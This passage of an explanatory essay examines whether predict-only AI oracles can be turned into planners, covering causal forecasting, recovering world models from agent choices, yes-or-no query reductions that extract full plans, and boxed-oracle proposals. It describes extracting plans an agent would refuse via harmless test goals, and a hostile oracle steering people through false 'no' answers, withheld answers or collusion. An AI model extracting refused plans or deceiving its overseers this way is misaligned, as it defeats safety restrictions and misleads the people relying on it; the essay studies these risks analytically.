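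Conditioning on success repeats the error. Only 39 per cent of the patients who recovered had the treatment, so copying them would mean refusing it more often than patients do now. Stronger selection moved the user towards the best route in the airport example, but here it moves the user towards the worse choice. Among groups of three recovered patients who all had the same kind of care, 79 per cent are untreated.

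The last two rows of the table differ because one is about observation and the other is about intervention. P(recovery | treated) is the recovery rate among the patients doctors chose to treat. P(recovery | do(treat)) is what the recovery rate would be if everyone got the treatment. Treating everyone removes the link between severity and treatment, so the calculation uses the shares of severe and mild cases among all patients: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%.

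In this example the user can work out the effects of intervening from five ordinary forecasts: the four recovery rates in the first two rows and the share of severe cases. If severity is the only confounder, a doctor treating one patient with a severe case needs only the two recovery rates for severe cases, and can compare 50 per cent with 30. But the doctor has to know that severity matters, and can't learn this from the overall recovery rates. A rule that allowed forecasts of what people will observe, but not forecasts of what would happen if the user acted, would still let users make plans, but those plans would be less reliable, especially for users who know least about the subject.

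### Models that take their own actions as evidence

The same mistake can arise when a predictor acts on its own forecasts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. In these records, the expert's choice of box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is in box 1.

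Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random. If it then conditions on this choice as though the expert had made it, it will forecast a prize with certainty, since P(prize | box 1) = 1. The correct forecast is still one half, because the model made the choice itself and P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½. Asking what successful people did doesn't help either. The expert found the prize every time and opened each box equally often, so the user would get a random choice that works half the time and a forecast that it will always work. Ortega and colleagues conclude that planning by conditioning on a goal doesn't work in general.

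The error can also grow over time. In another of their examples, the model plays a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. In the records, an expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad lever as on the best one, so the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any other lever, should fall to a third of what they were. But an expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is the best. A model that treats its own pull as an expert's also multiplies the odds by six, so they double even though the lever paid nothing.

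When the model conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on a wrong lever in two of three 20-round runs. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this failure happens, but the arithmetic shows why it happens.

Ortega and colleagues also say that the difference between observing an action and choosing it should hardly matter to the forecast if what the model observes reveals the hidden factor, for example because the winning box has a glass lid. Where the factor stays hidden, they propose a different kind of training, in which the model acts and an expert then says what they would have done at that point. This can take a good deal of the expert's time, because the expert must be available throughout. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues regarded getting the same result from recordings alone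 as an open problem. They explained that more recordings would not solve it, because the hidden factor would be missing from those too.

### From plans back to forecasts

Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal, but the world model can also be recovered from the policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can see which actions a capable agent chooses for different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

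The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to in each state. The agent can get from any state to any other, always knows which state it is in, and doesn't choose at random. It must also be competent at goals that consist of several sub-goals in order, or of a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. If an action leads from one state to another with probability p, the agent's choices then give an estimate of p whose error is at most

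√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.3, the error in the estimate of p is at most 0.07 if the agent has a failure rate of 10 per cent on goals of depth 101. The bound is the same for an agent with a failure rate of 90 per cent at depth 901, so even a poor planner reveals a lot if it can pursue long enough goals. The bound is much less useful for rare events. For p = 0.01, a failure rate of 10 per cent at depth 101 gives a bound of about 0.015, which is larger than p itself, so the agent need not have learned anything about accidents that happen one time in a hundred.

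In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose it has to make ten trips by motorway, each with a 0.3 chance of arriving on time. Before setting off, it presses a green button or a red one. If it presses green, its goal is to be on time at most k times, and if it presses red, more than k times. The agent can't affect the traffic, so it does best to press the button for the more likely result.

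| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

An observer who raises k one step at a time sees the agent switch from red to green at k = 3. Dividing k − ½ by the number of trips gives an estimate of 0.25, reasonably close to the true 0.3. With 100 trips, the agent switches at k = 30, and the estimate is 0.295. The agent never states a probability, and it doesn't have to make the trips, because the observer only needs to see which button it would press. The estimate is less reliable if the agent is less competent. An agent with a failure rate of 50 per cent might switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, which gives estimates from 0.15 to 0.35.

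The method needs goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses actions perfectly for their immediate results need not reveal any probabilities. Someone who always takes the train shows that it is at least as good as the motorway, but they would make the same choice whether the chances were 0.8 and 0.3 or 0.2 and 0.1. The bets avoid this problem by making the agent compare a probability with one half.

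The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. For the least experienced agents and goals of depth 10, the recovered probabilities were wrong by 0.171 on average. For the most experienced agents and depths of 200 or more, the average error was 0.031. Deeper goals barely reduced the error for the least experienced agents, and it never fell below 0.155, presumably because these agents had little more knowledge to reveal. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption of competence, but the method still worked well on average.

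Each of these agents planned with an explicit world model, but the extraction program had access only to the agent's choices, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour. The claim that an agent built without a world model must contain the same information depends on the theorem. The theorem shows that an observer can get this information from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

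Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose at random. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half. In the button example, an agent that tosses a coin wins its bet half the time whatever k is, so it always has at least half the best possible chance, but we can learn nothing about the traffic from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

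These results matter for any rule that lets an AI plan only for harmless goals. Richens and colleagues observe that a world model can yield good policies for any well-defined objective. Someone could in principle ask an agent for its choices on a set of harmless test goals, recover the probabilities and then compute a plan for a goal the agent would have refused. This is easy in the experiment's small world, which has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate. If the bets cover 100 attempts, an observer who halves the range of k with each question needs about seven questions per probability, or about 14,000 in all. But the number of probabilities grows with the square of the number of states. A world of 30 on-off switches has about 10^18 of them for every action, so nobody could recover that model one probability at a time.

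## How factual answers can yield plans and programs

Salt water freezes at a lower temperature than fresh water. Because of this fact, someone who wants a clear path in January will spread salt on it, and someone who wants to skate on a pond will keep salt away. In general, "A leads to G" gives a person a reason to do A only if they want G, so readers must add a goal of their own as the missing premise to get from the fact to an action.

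The question about salt is also the same whoever asks it, so an AI can't tell from the question how the person will use the answer. A rule about the form of the answers doesn't separate good users from bad ones either.

### Rewording a plan or a program

The simplest way to turn a plan into a factual statement is to change its grammar. "Leave home at 7.15, take the 7.40 and go straight to security" becomes "A traveller who leaves home at 7.15, takes the 7.40 and goes straight to security will catch the flight." A strict rule might count this as a forecast, but "Travellers who did these things caught their flights on 28 of the last 30 weekdays" is a fact about the past. Code is even easier to reword. "The following text, run as a program, prints the first hundred prime numbers" is a mathematical fact about the text, and anyone who reads it has the program. The "fact mode" in LawZero's Scientist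 AI proposal also has to deal with factual statements that contain plans or programs.

A user who asks "Would I catch the flight if I left at 7.15 and took the 7.40?" has already done the planning, so rewording a plan as a question doesn't find the plan. Under a rule that allowed only yes-or-no answers, users couldn't ask what successful people did. But computer scientists have long known that users could still get the steps from such answers by asking whether a plan exists.

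### Finding a solution by asking whether there is one

Suppose a host is deciding which of Ana, Ben and Cara to invite to dinner, and has three rules:

- At least one of Ana and Ben must come.
- If Ana comes, Cara must come too.
- Ben and Cara must not both come.

This is a small satisfiability problem, a puzzle in which each variable is true or false and the solver looks for values that satisfy every rule. The host has an oracle that outputs only whether a solution exists.

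| Question | Answer | What the host decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a guest list that meets the rules? | Yes | To keep asking |
| Is there one with Ana? | Yes | To invite Ana |
| Is there one with Ana and Ben? | No | To leave Ben out |
| Is there one with Ana and Cara but without Ben? | Yes | To invite Cara |

The host now has a complete guest list, though the oracle never gave one. The method works because each question is a satisfiability problem with some of the variables filled in. A puzzle with n variables takes n + 1 questions. For three guests, the host could just as easily have tried all eight possible lists, but for 50 guests there are about 10^15 possible lists, and the host would need only 51 questions.

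Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction, because it reduces searching for a solution to deciding whether one exists. Bellare and Goldwasser, in *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, count the reduction for satisfiability "among the most well known facts in the theory of computation". The method applies directly to plans. Suppose a plan has ten steps, with five possible actions at each. A user can ask whether any successful plan starts with one of the first two of those actions, then identify the first step with at most two more questions. Repeating this for every step takes at most 30 questions.

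*BQP, meet NP* (2024) explains that, on the hardest puzzles, an ordinary computer needs a number of questions roughly proportional to n, if satisfiability is as hard as most computer scientists believe. To see why, suppose that 100 questions were always enough for 10,000 variables. Someone without an oracle could then try all 2^100 possible sequences of answers and check the solution each one led to. This would still take far too long, but it would be vastly faster than trying 2^10,000 solutions, and the standard assumption rules out improvements on that scale. A cap on the number of questions is therefore somewhat effective.

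### Counting the questions for a text

A short answer can be found with only a few yes-or-no questions. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a genie that can answer only by pointing to evidence that people can check, such as the place to look for intact dinosaur DNA. He notes that a genie which said only "hotter" or "colder" would be more or less as useful, because the searcher can rule out about half the remaining possibilities each time. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so 49 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them.

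A written plan takes more questions. If a plan of 6,000 characters, or about 1,000 words, uses only letters and spaces, five questions are enough to identify each character, which makes 30,000 questions. But English is predictable, so many characters need fewer questions, and the one after "The train leaves from platfo" needs none. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured this predictability by having people guess the next letter of a text. He estimated that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information when the guesser can see the previous 100 characters. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so at that rate the plan needs between 3,600 and 7,800 answers.

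Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played the same game with language models instead of people. Their results fell within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters, and the models' guesses were still improving with 10,000 characters of context. For some kinds of text, their results allow a true figure of about half a bit, in which case 3,000 answers would be enough.

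To get close to these numbers, the questioner needs their own language model to split the likely continuations into two equally probable halves, and then asks which half contains the right one. An original plan may also take more questions than ordinary prose. Scheibner and colleagues found poems harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and the surprising parts of a plan are presumably the parts for which the questioner needs an oracle.

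A person asking one question every ten seconds would take about 17 hours to ask 6,000 questions. That is tedious, but a program could ask them instead.

All this assumes that the user wants one particular text. If many different plans would succeed, the user can need far fewer questions. The user could have a language model write candidate plans and then repeatedly halve the list, as in the earlier example, using the oracle's answers to choose which half to keep. If one plan in a million is good, as it was there, 22 answers would very probably be enough to get from a list of four million to a plan that works. The number of questions depends on how rare good plans are, not on how long they are. This method doesn't reduce the number of questions when a plan is so unusual that the language model would hardly ever write it, but for less original plans, a limit of a few dozen related questions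 might offer little protection.

### Limits on what the user may ask

Restricting the kind of question can achieve more than restricting the number of questions. A computer can quickly establish whether a 600-digit number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor numbers of that size in general. An oracle that said only whether numbers were prime would be no help in finding factors. If it also said whether a number had a factor between 2 and a chosen limit, its answers would reveal the factors. For 91, the answer is "no" with a limit of 6 and "yes" with a limit of 7, so 7 must be a factor. For a 600-digit number that isn't prime, about 1,000 such questions would find the smallest prime factor.

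The guest-list method similarly depended on questions that fixed some of the guests. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) reports a theorem by Bellare and Goldwasser that for some problems whose solutions are easy to check, yes-or-no answers about whether a solution exists aren't enough to find one efficiently, unless two classes of very long computations, EE and NEE, are equal. Whether they are equal is a question like P versus NP, but about much larger computations. The theorem assumes an oracle that decides only the original problem. If an oracle answers arbitrary questions in English, the user can get around this limit by asking whether any solution begins in a certain way.

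It also matters whether each question can depend on earlier answers. Suppose the host had to write all the questions in advance, and asked separately whether any valid list included Ana, whether any included Ben and whether any included Cara. The oracle would truthfully answer "yes" three times, but inviting all three would break the last rule. The answers refer to two different lists, one with Ana and Cara and the other with only Ben.

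*Finding a Hidden Edge* (2022) studies this difficulty using a hidden network of points, some of which are joined. The questioner may pick any group of points and ask whether it contains a joined pair, and must eventually name one. With 1,000 points, someone who can choose each question after hearing the last answer needs about 20 questions. Someone who has to fix the list in advance needs about one for each of the 499,500 possible pairs. To see this, start with every pair joined and repeatedly remove whichever join the questioner would name. Each removal must turn at least one "yes" into a "no", or the questioner would go on naming a pair that is no longer joined. No answer can change from "yes" to "no" twice, so there must be at least as many questions as changes. (Choosing the groups at random can reduce the number a good deal.)

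Forbidding linked questions can thus make extraction take thousands of times more work. But the host could get around this limit by asking about one specific solution, for example whether Ben is on the valid list that comes first alphabetically. Three such questions, all written in advance, would reveal the whole list. The rule would have to forbid these questions too, or a user could spell out a long text in the same way.

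### What the oracle has to get right

In this reduction, a one-word answer can take the oracle as much searching as the plan itself would. To answer correctly whether any 6,000-character plan for curing a disease begins with the word "First", the oracle needs information about all such plans. Limiting the length of answers therefore doesn't remove the danger that Yudkowsky and Wentworth saw in the search.

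Small errors also accumulate. If each answer is right 99.9 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance of 6,000 correct answers in a row is about one in 400. The user can sometimes notice a mistake because the oracle later answers that no continuation of the text is possible, and can then go back a few steps. Repeating a question helps only if the oracle doesn't make the same mistake again.

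High average accuracy may not be enough either. *Average-Case Complexity* describes an oracle that answers almost every question correctly and is wrong only on questions very close to the solution. A user who keeps halving the possibilities will end up asking those questions. The paper gives a remedy by Ben-David and colleagues, in which the user asks for the digits of a single solution instead of narrowing down the possibilities, but this still requires an oracle that is right about most puzzles.

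A dishonest oracle can do more damage with a false "no" than with a false "yes". If it falsely told the host that no list included Ana, the host would invite only Ben. That list meets all the rules, so the host would never discover the lie, and the oracle would have chosen who came to dinner. A false "yes" would leave the host with a list that broke a rule, which the host could detect by checking it.

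An oracle that answers truthfully can't control which solution the user finds. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, imagines a hostile AI that sends proofs to an automatic checker, which tells people only whether the AI has found a valid one. They ask first for the length of the shortest proof and then for its digits, one by one. Christiano called knowing that a solution exists "almost as helpful as knowing the solution". His method leads to the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so the AI can't choose a proof that also contains a threat or a harmful program. Text extracted this way may be safer than the same kind of text delivered whole for someone who distrusts the AI's aims, but it is no less useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

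The argument still requires an honest "no". Christiano hoped to get one by rewarding an AI that found a proof and destroying one that didn't. Readers objected that several such AIs might cooperate to mislead people, and he added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* instead suggests interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover answers a series of partly random challenges. This lets a much weaker checker confirm a "no" as well as a "yes". The post does not settle how much extra computation the prover would need. It also warns that an AI could still steer people by refusing to answer some questions, which it calls a potentially fatal obstacle.

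### Proofs that contain programs

A user who wants a program may not need thousands of questions. Some mathematical proofs already contain one. Take the claim that for every whole number n there is a whole number q such that n is either 2q or 2q + 1. A proof can start at zero and work upwards:

1. For n = 0, take q = 0, since 0 = 2 × 0.
2. If n = 2q, then n + 1 = 2q + 1, so the same q works for the next number.
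3. If n = 2q + 1, then n + 1 = 2(q + 1), so q + 1 works for the next number.

This proves the claim for every n, and it is also a program for dividing by two. To halve 5, the program starts with q = 0 and counts up from zero, adding 1 to q at every second step. The values of q for the numbers 0 to 5 are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, and 5 = 2 × 2 + 1.

The proof is constructive, meaning it shows how to find the q that it claims exists. "For every n" becomes a program's input and "there is a q" becomes its output. The two cases become an "if" instruction, and the step from each number to the next becomes a loop. Logicians call this general relationship between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence, after Haskell Curry and William Howard. Some proof-checking software, such as Coq, can automatically turn a suitable proof into a working program. So if an oracle is allowed to state mathematical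 facts and prove them constructively, a user who wants a program that sorts lists can ask for a proof that every list has a sorted version.

The resulting program may be inefficient. Halving a billion by this method, for example, takes a billion steps. Many proofs aren't constructive at all. One such proof concerns the game of Chomp, in which two players share a rectangular bar of chocolate whose bottom-left square is poisoned. Each in turn picks a square and eats it along with everything above it and to its right, and whoever eats the poison loses. On any bar with more than one square, the first player can win. Suppose she begins by eating only the top-right square. If that isn't a winning move, her opponent has a winning reply, and she could have reached the resulting position with her own first move. Either way she has a winning first move, but the proof doesn't identify it.

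Here, a fact establishes that a plan exists but doesn't supply it. On a ten-by-ten bar, though, a player could find a winning opening by asking seven questions of the form "Is there a winning opening among these squares?", and could repeat the process at each turn.

### An oracle that only says whether a proof exists

The most restricted oracle in this literature gives people only a 1 or a 0, not a plan or a proof. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Yudkowsky and others, is a dialogue in which Alice proposes ever safer question-answering AIs and Bob finds fault with each. Alice begins with an AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon and ends with one that tries to prove theorems people have chosen in advance. The proofs must use the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. A checker reads the AI's attempt and outputs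 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not, after which thermite destroys it.

This is safer than asking a distrusted AI for one bit of advice. Alice had earlier suggested asking which of two policies was better, and Bob replied that an AI with bad aims could steer the future by naming whichever policy suited it, whatever the truth was. With the checker, the AI can't get a 1 for a statement without a valid proof, and it can't smuggle out a message in the proof because nobody reads it. It can still withhold a proof, so a 0 means only that it didn't supply one. Even an honest AI would sometimes fail, because a perfect provability oracle could also tell whether any program will eventually stop, as *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* explains for a weaker set of axioms. Alan Turing proved that no computer program can do that.

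Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work" but calls it useless. He says researchers at MIRI rarely know exactly which theorem they want proved, because most of their work is coming up with theorems. By his estimate, such a box would have advanced their field by a week or perhaps a month. Alice then suggests letting the AI propose theorems too, but Bob objects that this would again give it a rich channel for influencing people.

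Bob sets a high standard because he wants something that would protect the world from other dangerous AIs. Alice estimates that the box might bring more mathematical progress than people could make in 200 years, which almost anyone else would consider useful. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* expects uses in finance and materials science, and argues that few people have looked for them because the search takes deep knowledge of both mathematics and a second field, and earns nothing until such an AI exists. Aaronson raises a similar puzzle about an oracle that determines whether a program will stop. He asks which program people should write to get the answer that would help civilisation most, and whether the oracle could help cure cancer, but leaves both questions open.

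The provability oracle can also yield texts if people may use it repeatedly. A comment under the Arbital page points out that it is about as powerful as a good solver of satisfiability problems, and that a user can ask whether some solution starts with 1 or with 0. The solution could be a program that meets a formal specification. A specification for sorting is easy to state, since the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Nobody has written a comparable specification for curing cancer, and *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* identifies the main obstacle as the lack of mathematical definitions for the questions people care about. The user has to state the goal in the language of set theory, which may be harder than asking several thousand questions.

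People could do without a definition by judging the solutions themselves, as they would with Aaronson's genie. But then Armstrong's worry about summaries also applies, because a long series of correct answers may describe a plan that is convincing but not good.

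## Experiments that turn trained predictors into planners

The mathematics of planning from forecasts assumed that every forecast was correct. Trained predictors make mistakes, and a program that always takes the action with the best forecast tends to choose actions whose forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose 100 routes each have a 50 per cent chance of arriving on time, and the forecasts are typically wrong by about 5 percentage points in either direction. The highest forecast will usually be above 60 per cent, although that route is no better than the others. Experiments are needed to find out whether a predictor still works as a planner despite such errors.

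### Asking for a high score

A predictor can be turned into a planner by training it on recordings of past attempts and then asking it to predict the next action in a high-scoring attempt. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Decision Transformer* with the type of neural network used in chatbots. Their network couldn't practise and learned only from recordings of video games and simulated robots.

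For each moment in a recording, the network receives the total reward still to come, what the player could see, and what the player did. In a game that gave 0, 1, 0 and 2 points over four moves, the totals still to come would be 3, 3, 2 and 2. The network learns to predict each action from the total, the view and the recent past. To play a new game, a program enters a target total, carries out the action the network predicts, subtracts any points earned from the target, and repeats the process. The network only forecasts what players with that many points still to come did next, but the program uses the forecast as an instruction.

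This can work even if nobody in the recordings was trying to reach the goal. In the game Key-to-Door, the player must pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. Players who moved at random succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time after training on 1,000 random games, and 94.6 per cent after training on 10,000. A network that imitated the successful games did about as well, with 69.9 and 95.1 per cent.

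Chen and colleagues mainly compared their method with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to reward. CQL also learns from recordings, but it estimates the value of each action and deliberately keeps those estimates low. It reached only about 13 per cent at Key-to-Door, because it had trouble connecting the key with a reward that came much later. The results on four Atari video games were mixed. In the table, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer.

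| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitating all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The lead in Breakout is uncertain because the result varied by almost 100 points across three training runs. On nine tests with simulated walking and running robots, where 100 is an expert's score, Chen and colleagues reported an average of 74.7 for their method and 63.9 for CQL. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) gives CQL 77.6 on the same nine combinations of robot and recordings, which would put CQL slightly ahead. Asking a predictor for a high score therefore seems to have worked about as well as a method designed for choosing actions.

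The robot tests also show where the improvement comes from. The next table averages the scores of three robots for each kind of recording.

| Who made the recordings | Imitating all recordings | Asking for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| A mediocre controller | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| A learner, from its first attempts until it was mediocre | 22.9 | 62.0 |
| A mediocre controller and an expert, in equal amounts | 58.7 | 100.8 |

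Asking for a high score helped a great deal when the recordings contained both good and bad attempts, because the network could imitate the good ones, but it didn't help when all the attempts were mediocre. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, since conditioning can only select from the behaviour in the data. Seaquest was a partial exception, because the network sometimes scored higher than the best recorded game when asked to.

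### Luck and missing recordings

Most of these tests involved little or no chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested Decision Transformer on three tasks in which chance matters. One closely resembled the investor's choice between saving and gambling. A safe action always earned 1 point, but the network also kept choosing gambles and averaged −0.02. CQL learned to take the safe action every time.

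The second task was Connect Four against an opponent who neglected the rightmost column a fifth of the time. Some of the recorded games came from a player who always dropped pieces there, a strategy that wins only if the opponent fails to block. A network that copies winners will copy this player too. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much this hurt Decision Transformer's results. Its best average score is 0.8 in the table, where 1 means winning every game, but in the text the average never exceeds 0.2, which corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of games.

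The third task was a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, which Decision Transformer won 57 per cent of the time and CQL 70 per cent. Increasing the training data from 5 per cent of the recordings to all five million frames didn't help Decision Transformer. More recordings show more accurately what winners did, but they don't separate the skilful winners from the lucky ones.

Paster and colleagues solved much of this problem with a method called ESPER. It sorts the recordings into groups so that knowing a recording's group doesn't help predict the chance events in it. It then replaces each recording's score with the average for its group. A user who asks for a high score now gets behaviour that scores well on average. ESPER matched CQL at gambling and beat it at the other two tasks, scoring 0.99 at Connect Four and winning 81 per cent of games at 2048. But it needs a second predictor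 to forecast how the world will respond to each action. Levine's correction for lucky outcomes had a similar drawback.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how much chance the original method can tolerate. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point. The user asks for a total that a share α of the recordings achieved, and at each step there is a probability of at most ε that the world does something unexpected. Then, with unlimited data, the average result falls short of the requested total by at most

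ε(1/α + 2)H²

If there are ten steps, one recording in ten achieved the requested total, and one step in a thousand brings a surprise, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If one step in a hundred brings a surprise, the limit rises to 12 points, so the formula guarantees nothing. If there are no surprises, the user gets the requested total, and can get the best possible one by asking for it, provided it appears in the data. The user therefore needs to know what that total is.

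Even in tasks that involve no chance, conditioning can need a very large number of recordings. In one 20-step example that Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed, it needs about ten billion to learn the right first move. Conditioning uses the total score, while ordinary reinforcement learning can use the reward for each step. Suppose people guess on a ten-question quiz and get each question right one time in ten. Only one answer sheet in ten billion will be perfect, but if someone marks each question separately, a few dozen sheets may be enough to work out all the right answers.

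Another test of the problem used a dot that wandered at random around a screen. The dot earned a point for each moment in a central goal and lost one for each moment in a ring around the goal. On nearly every path that reached the goal, it spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any recording had a positive total. The networks that were given a high score as a target never learned to reach it. When the dot earned more the closer it came to the goal, the networks did well, though not as well as the best reinforcement learning method.

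Conditioning on a total also makes it hard to combine recordings. One traveller's diary might describe going from home to the station for lunch, and another's going from an office to the station and on to the airport. Together, the diaries show how to get from home to the airport. But neither traveller made the whole trip, so asking what people who made it did gives no answer. Researchers call combining such pieces stitching. It matters in AntMaze, a set of tests in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze using recordings of other journeys. In the scores Janner and colleagues collected, Decision Transformer succeeded 59 per cent of the time in the smallest maze and never in the four tests with larger ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), averaged 63 per cent across all five.

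The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching "the central limitation" of the approach and covers later variants designed to address it. Researchers still use conditioning on a score. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a user can ask for several scores at once, such as high reward and low risk.

### Searching a predictor's forecasts

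A program can also search among forecasts for the best course of action. Janner and colleagues trained a network called Trajectory Transformer to predict what a simulated robot would do, what would happen to it and how much reward it would get. They then planned with beam search, which language software uses to find a probable sentence. Beam search extends several candidate sentences one word at a time and keeps only the most probable ones. In Trajectory Transformer, the candidates are possible futures, and the search keeps those with the most predicted reward. The robot carries out the first action of the best future, and the program searches again from the resulting state.

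Trajectory Transformer uses this kind of search partly to avoid exploiting the predictor's mistakes. If a program may consider any action, looking for the highest predicted reward is much like looking for an input that fools the network. Trajectory Transformer considers only actions that its network predicts are likely, given the recordings, so it makes forecasts about fairly familiar situations. Its forecasts were also unusually accurate. People could not tell 100 predicted steps of a simulated humanoid's movement from the actual simulation by eye, while an earlier type of model was accurate for only a few dozen steps.

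On the nine robot tests, the better version of Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, slightly more than the 77.6 listed for CQL. But small design choices could matter a lot. The network represents continuous quantities such as speed as a limited number of categories. One running robot scored 40.8 when the categories were equally wide and 95.0 when each contained the same amount of data. The search could also take several seconds to choose an action, which is too slow for most robots in motion.

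For the mazes, Janner and colleagues replaced the network's own estimates of future reward with estimates from IQL. The combination averaged 84 per cent, better than IQL alone. The predictor searched well, but much of the information about which way to go came from IQL, a system trained to choose actions.

These experiments were all simulations, but Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used a video predictor to control real robot arms. They first trained a network to predict hidden parts of videos, using more than a million hours of internet video. The network predicted a summary of each hidden part instead of every pixel, so it could follow a moving object without having to predict every blade of grass. At this stage, it had no information about what a robot's actions do.

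The researchers then trained a second network, using the first one's summaries, to predict what a robot's camera would show after each movement of the arm. They used less than 62 hours of robot video, or roughly one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video. A person gives the system a picture of the desired result. A program then searches for a series of movements whose predicted result matches the picture, has the arm make the first one, takes a new camera image and repeats the search.

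This worked on robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed any of the training data. The arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, although nobody had trained the system on those tasks or given it a reward. Assran and colleagues say that the planner works from given sub-goals, so people did some of the planning by dividing a task into stages and supplying a picture for each. Even so, this is good evidence for claim 3, that a program can turn forecasts into action automatically. Most of the training concerned only what videos show, and comparatively little concerned actions.

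*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested whether a predictor handles interventions correctly. Experiments with robots that pick up cups show little about this, so the paper used artificial systems whose true workings were known. Each system consisted of 10 or 20 quantities that affected one another over time, as the settings and workloads of a computer network might. An action set one quantity to a chosen value. The planner received six possible actions, used a predictor to simulate three steps after each, and rejected any action predicted to push a certain quantity past a safety limit. It then chose the most useful remaining action, or did nothing if none remained.

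One predictor represented each quantity separately, learned which others affected it, and treated an action as replacing whatever normally determined the quantity it changed, which is how do(a) works. Madapathi compared it with three ordinary predictors that treated an action as another input. In the table, 0 means the planner chose unsafe actions as rarely as one using a correct model of the system, and 1 means it chose them as often as one using a model in which actions had no effect.

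| Predictor | 10 quantities, action sets one | 10 quantities, action sets two | 20 quantities, action sets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanism for each quantity | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best ordinary predictor | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Separate mechanisms for quantities the network invented | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

If the fully informed planner chose an unsafe action 10 per cent of the time and the planner that ignores effects did so 34 per cent of the time, a score of 0.25 would mean choosing an unsafe action 16 per cent of the time. The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is small enough to be noise. The advantage was clearer when actions set two quantities at once, which never happened in the training data.

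Simple code removed part of the difference by overwriting the quantities that an action had set and leaving the ordinary predictor to forecast the rest. In the smaller systems, this reduced one predictor's score from 0.49 to 0.38 and another's from 0.45 to 0.36. The table already uses the corrected version wherever it was better. Anyone who knows which quantities an action sets can add this code. The predictor in the third row got these quantities wrong. Its network learned its own set, and the actions then changed the wrong ones.

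The training data also made the task easier than many real ones. In half of the recorded steps, an action set a randomly chosen quantity to a random value, so no other factor influenced the choice in the way that the severity of a patient's illness influences a doctor's choice of treatment. Madapathi notes that an ordinary predictor can learn the effects of interventions from such data if its inputs include everything relevant. The artificial systems closely matched the assumptions behind the structured predictor, and the study did not include language models.

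The paper replaces an earlier version that claimed a 36-fold improvement in safety. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the earlier model hadn't learned any connections between quantities, and that the test mostly measured how well predictors performed on values outside their training range. When the values were within that range, the rival predictor's rate of unsafe choices fell from 15.6 to 2 per cent.

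### Sampling harder from a language model

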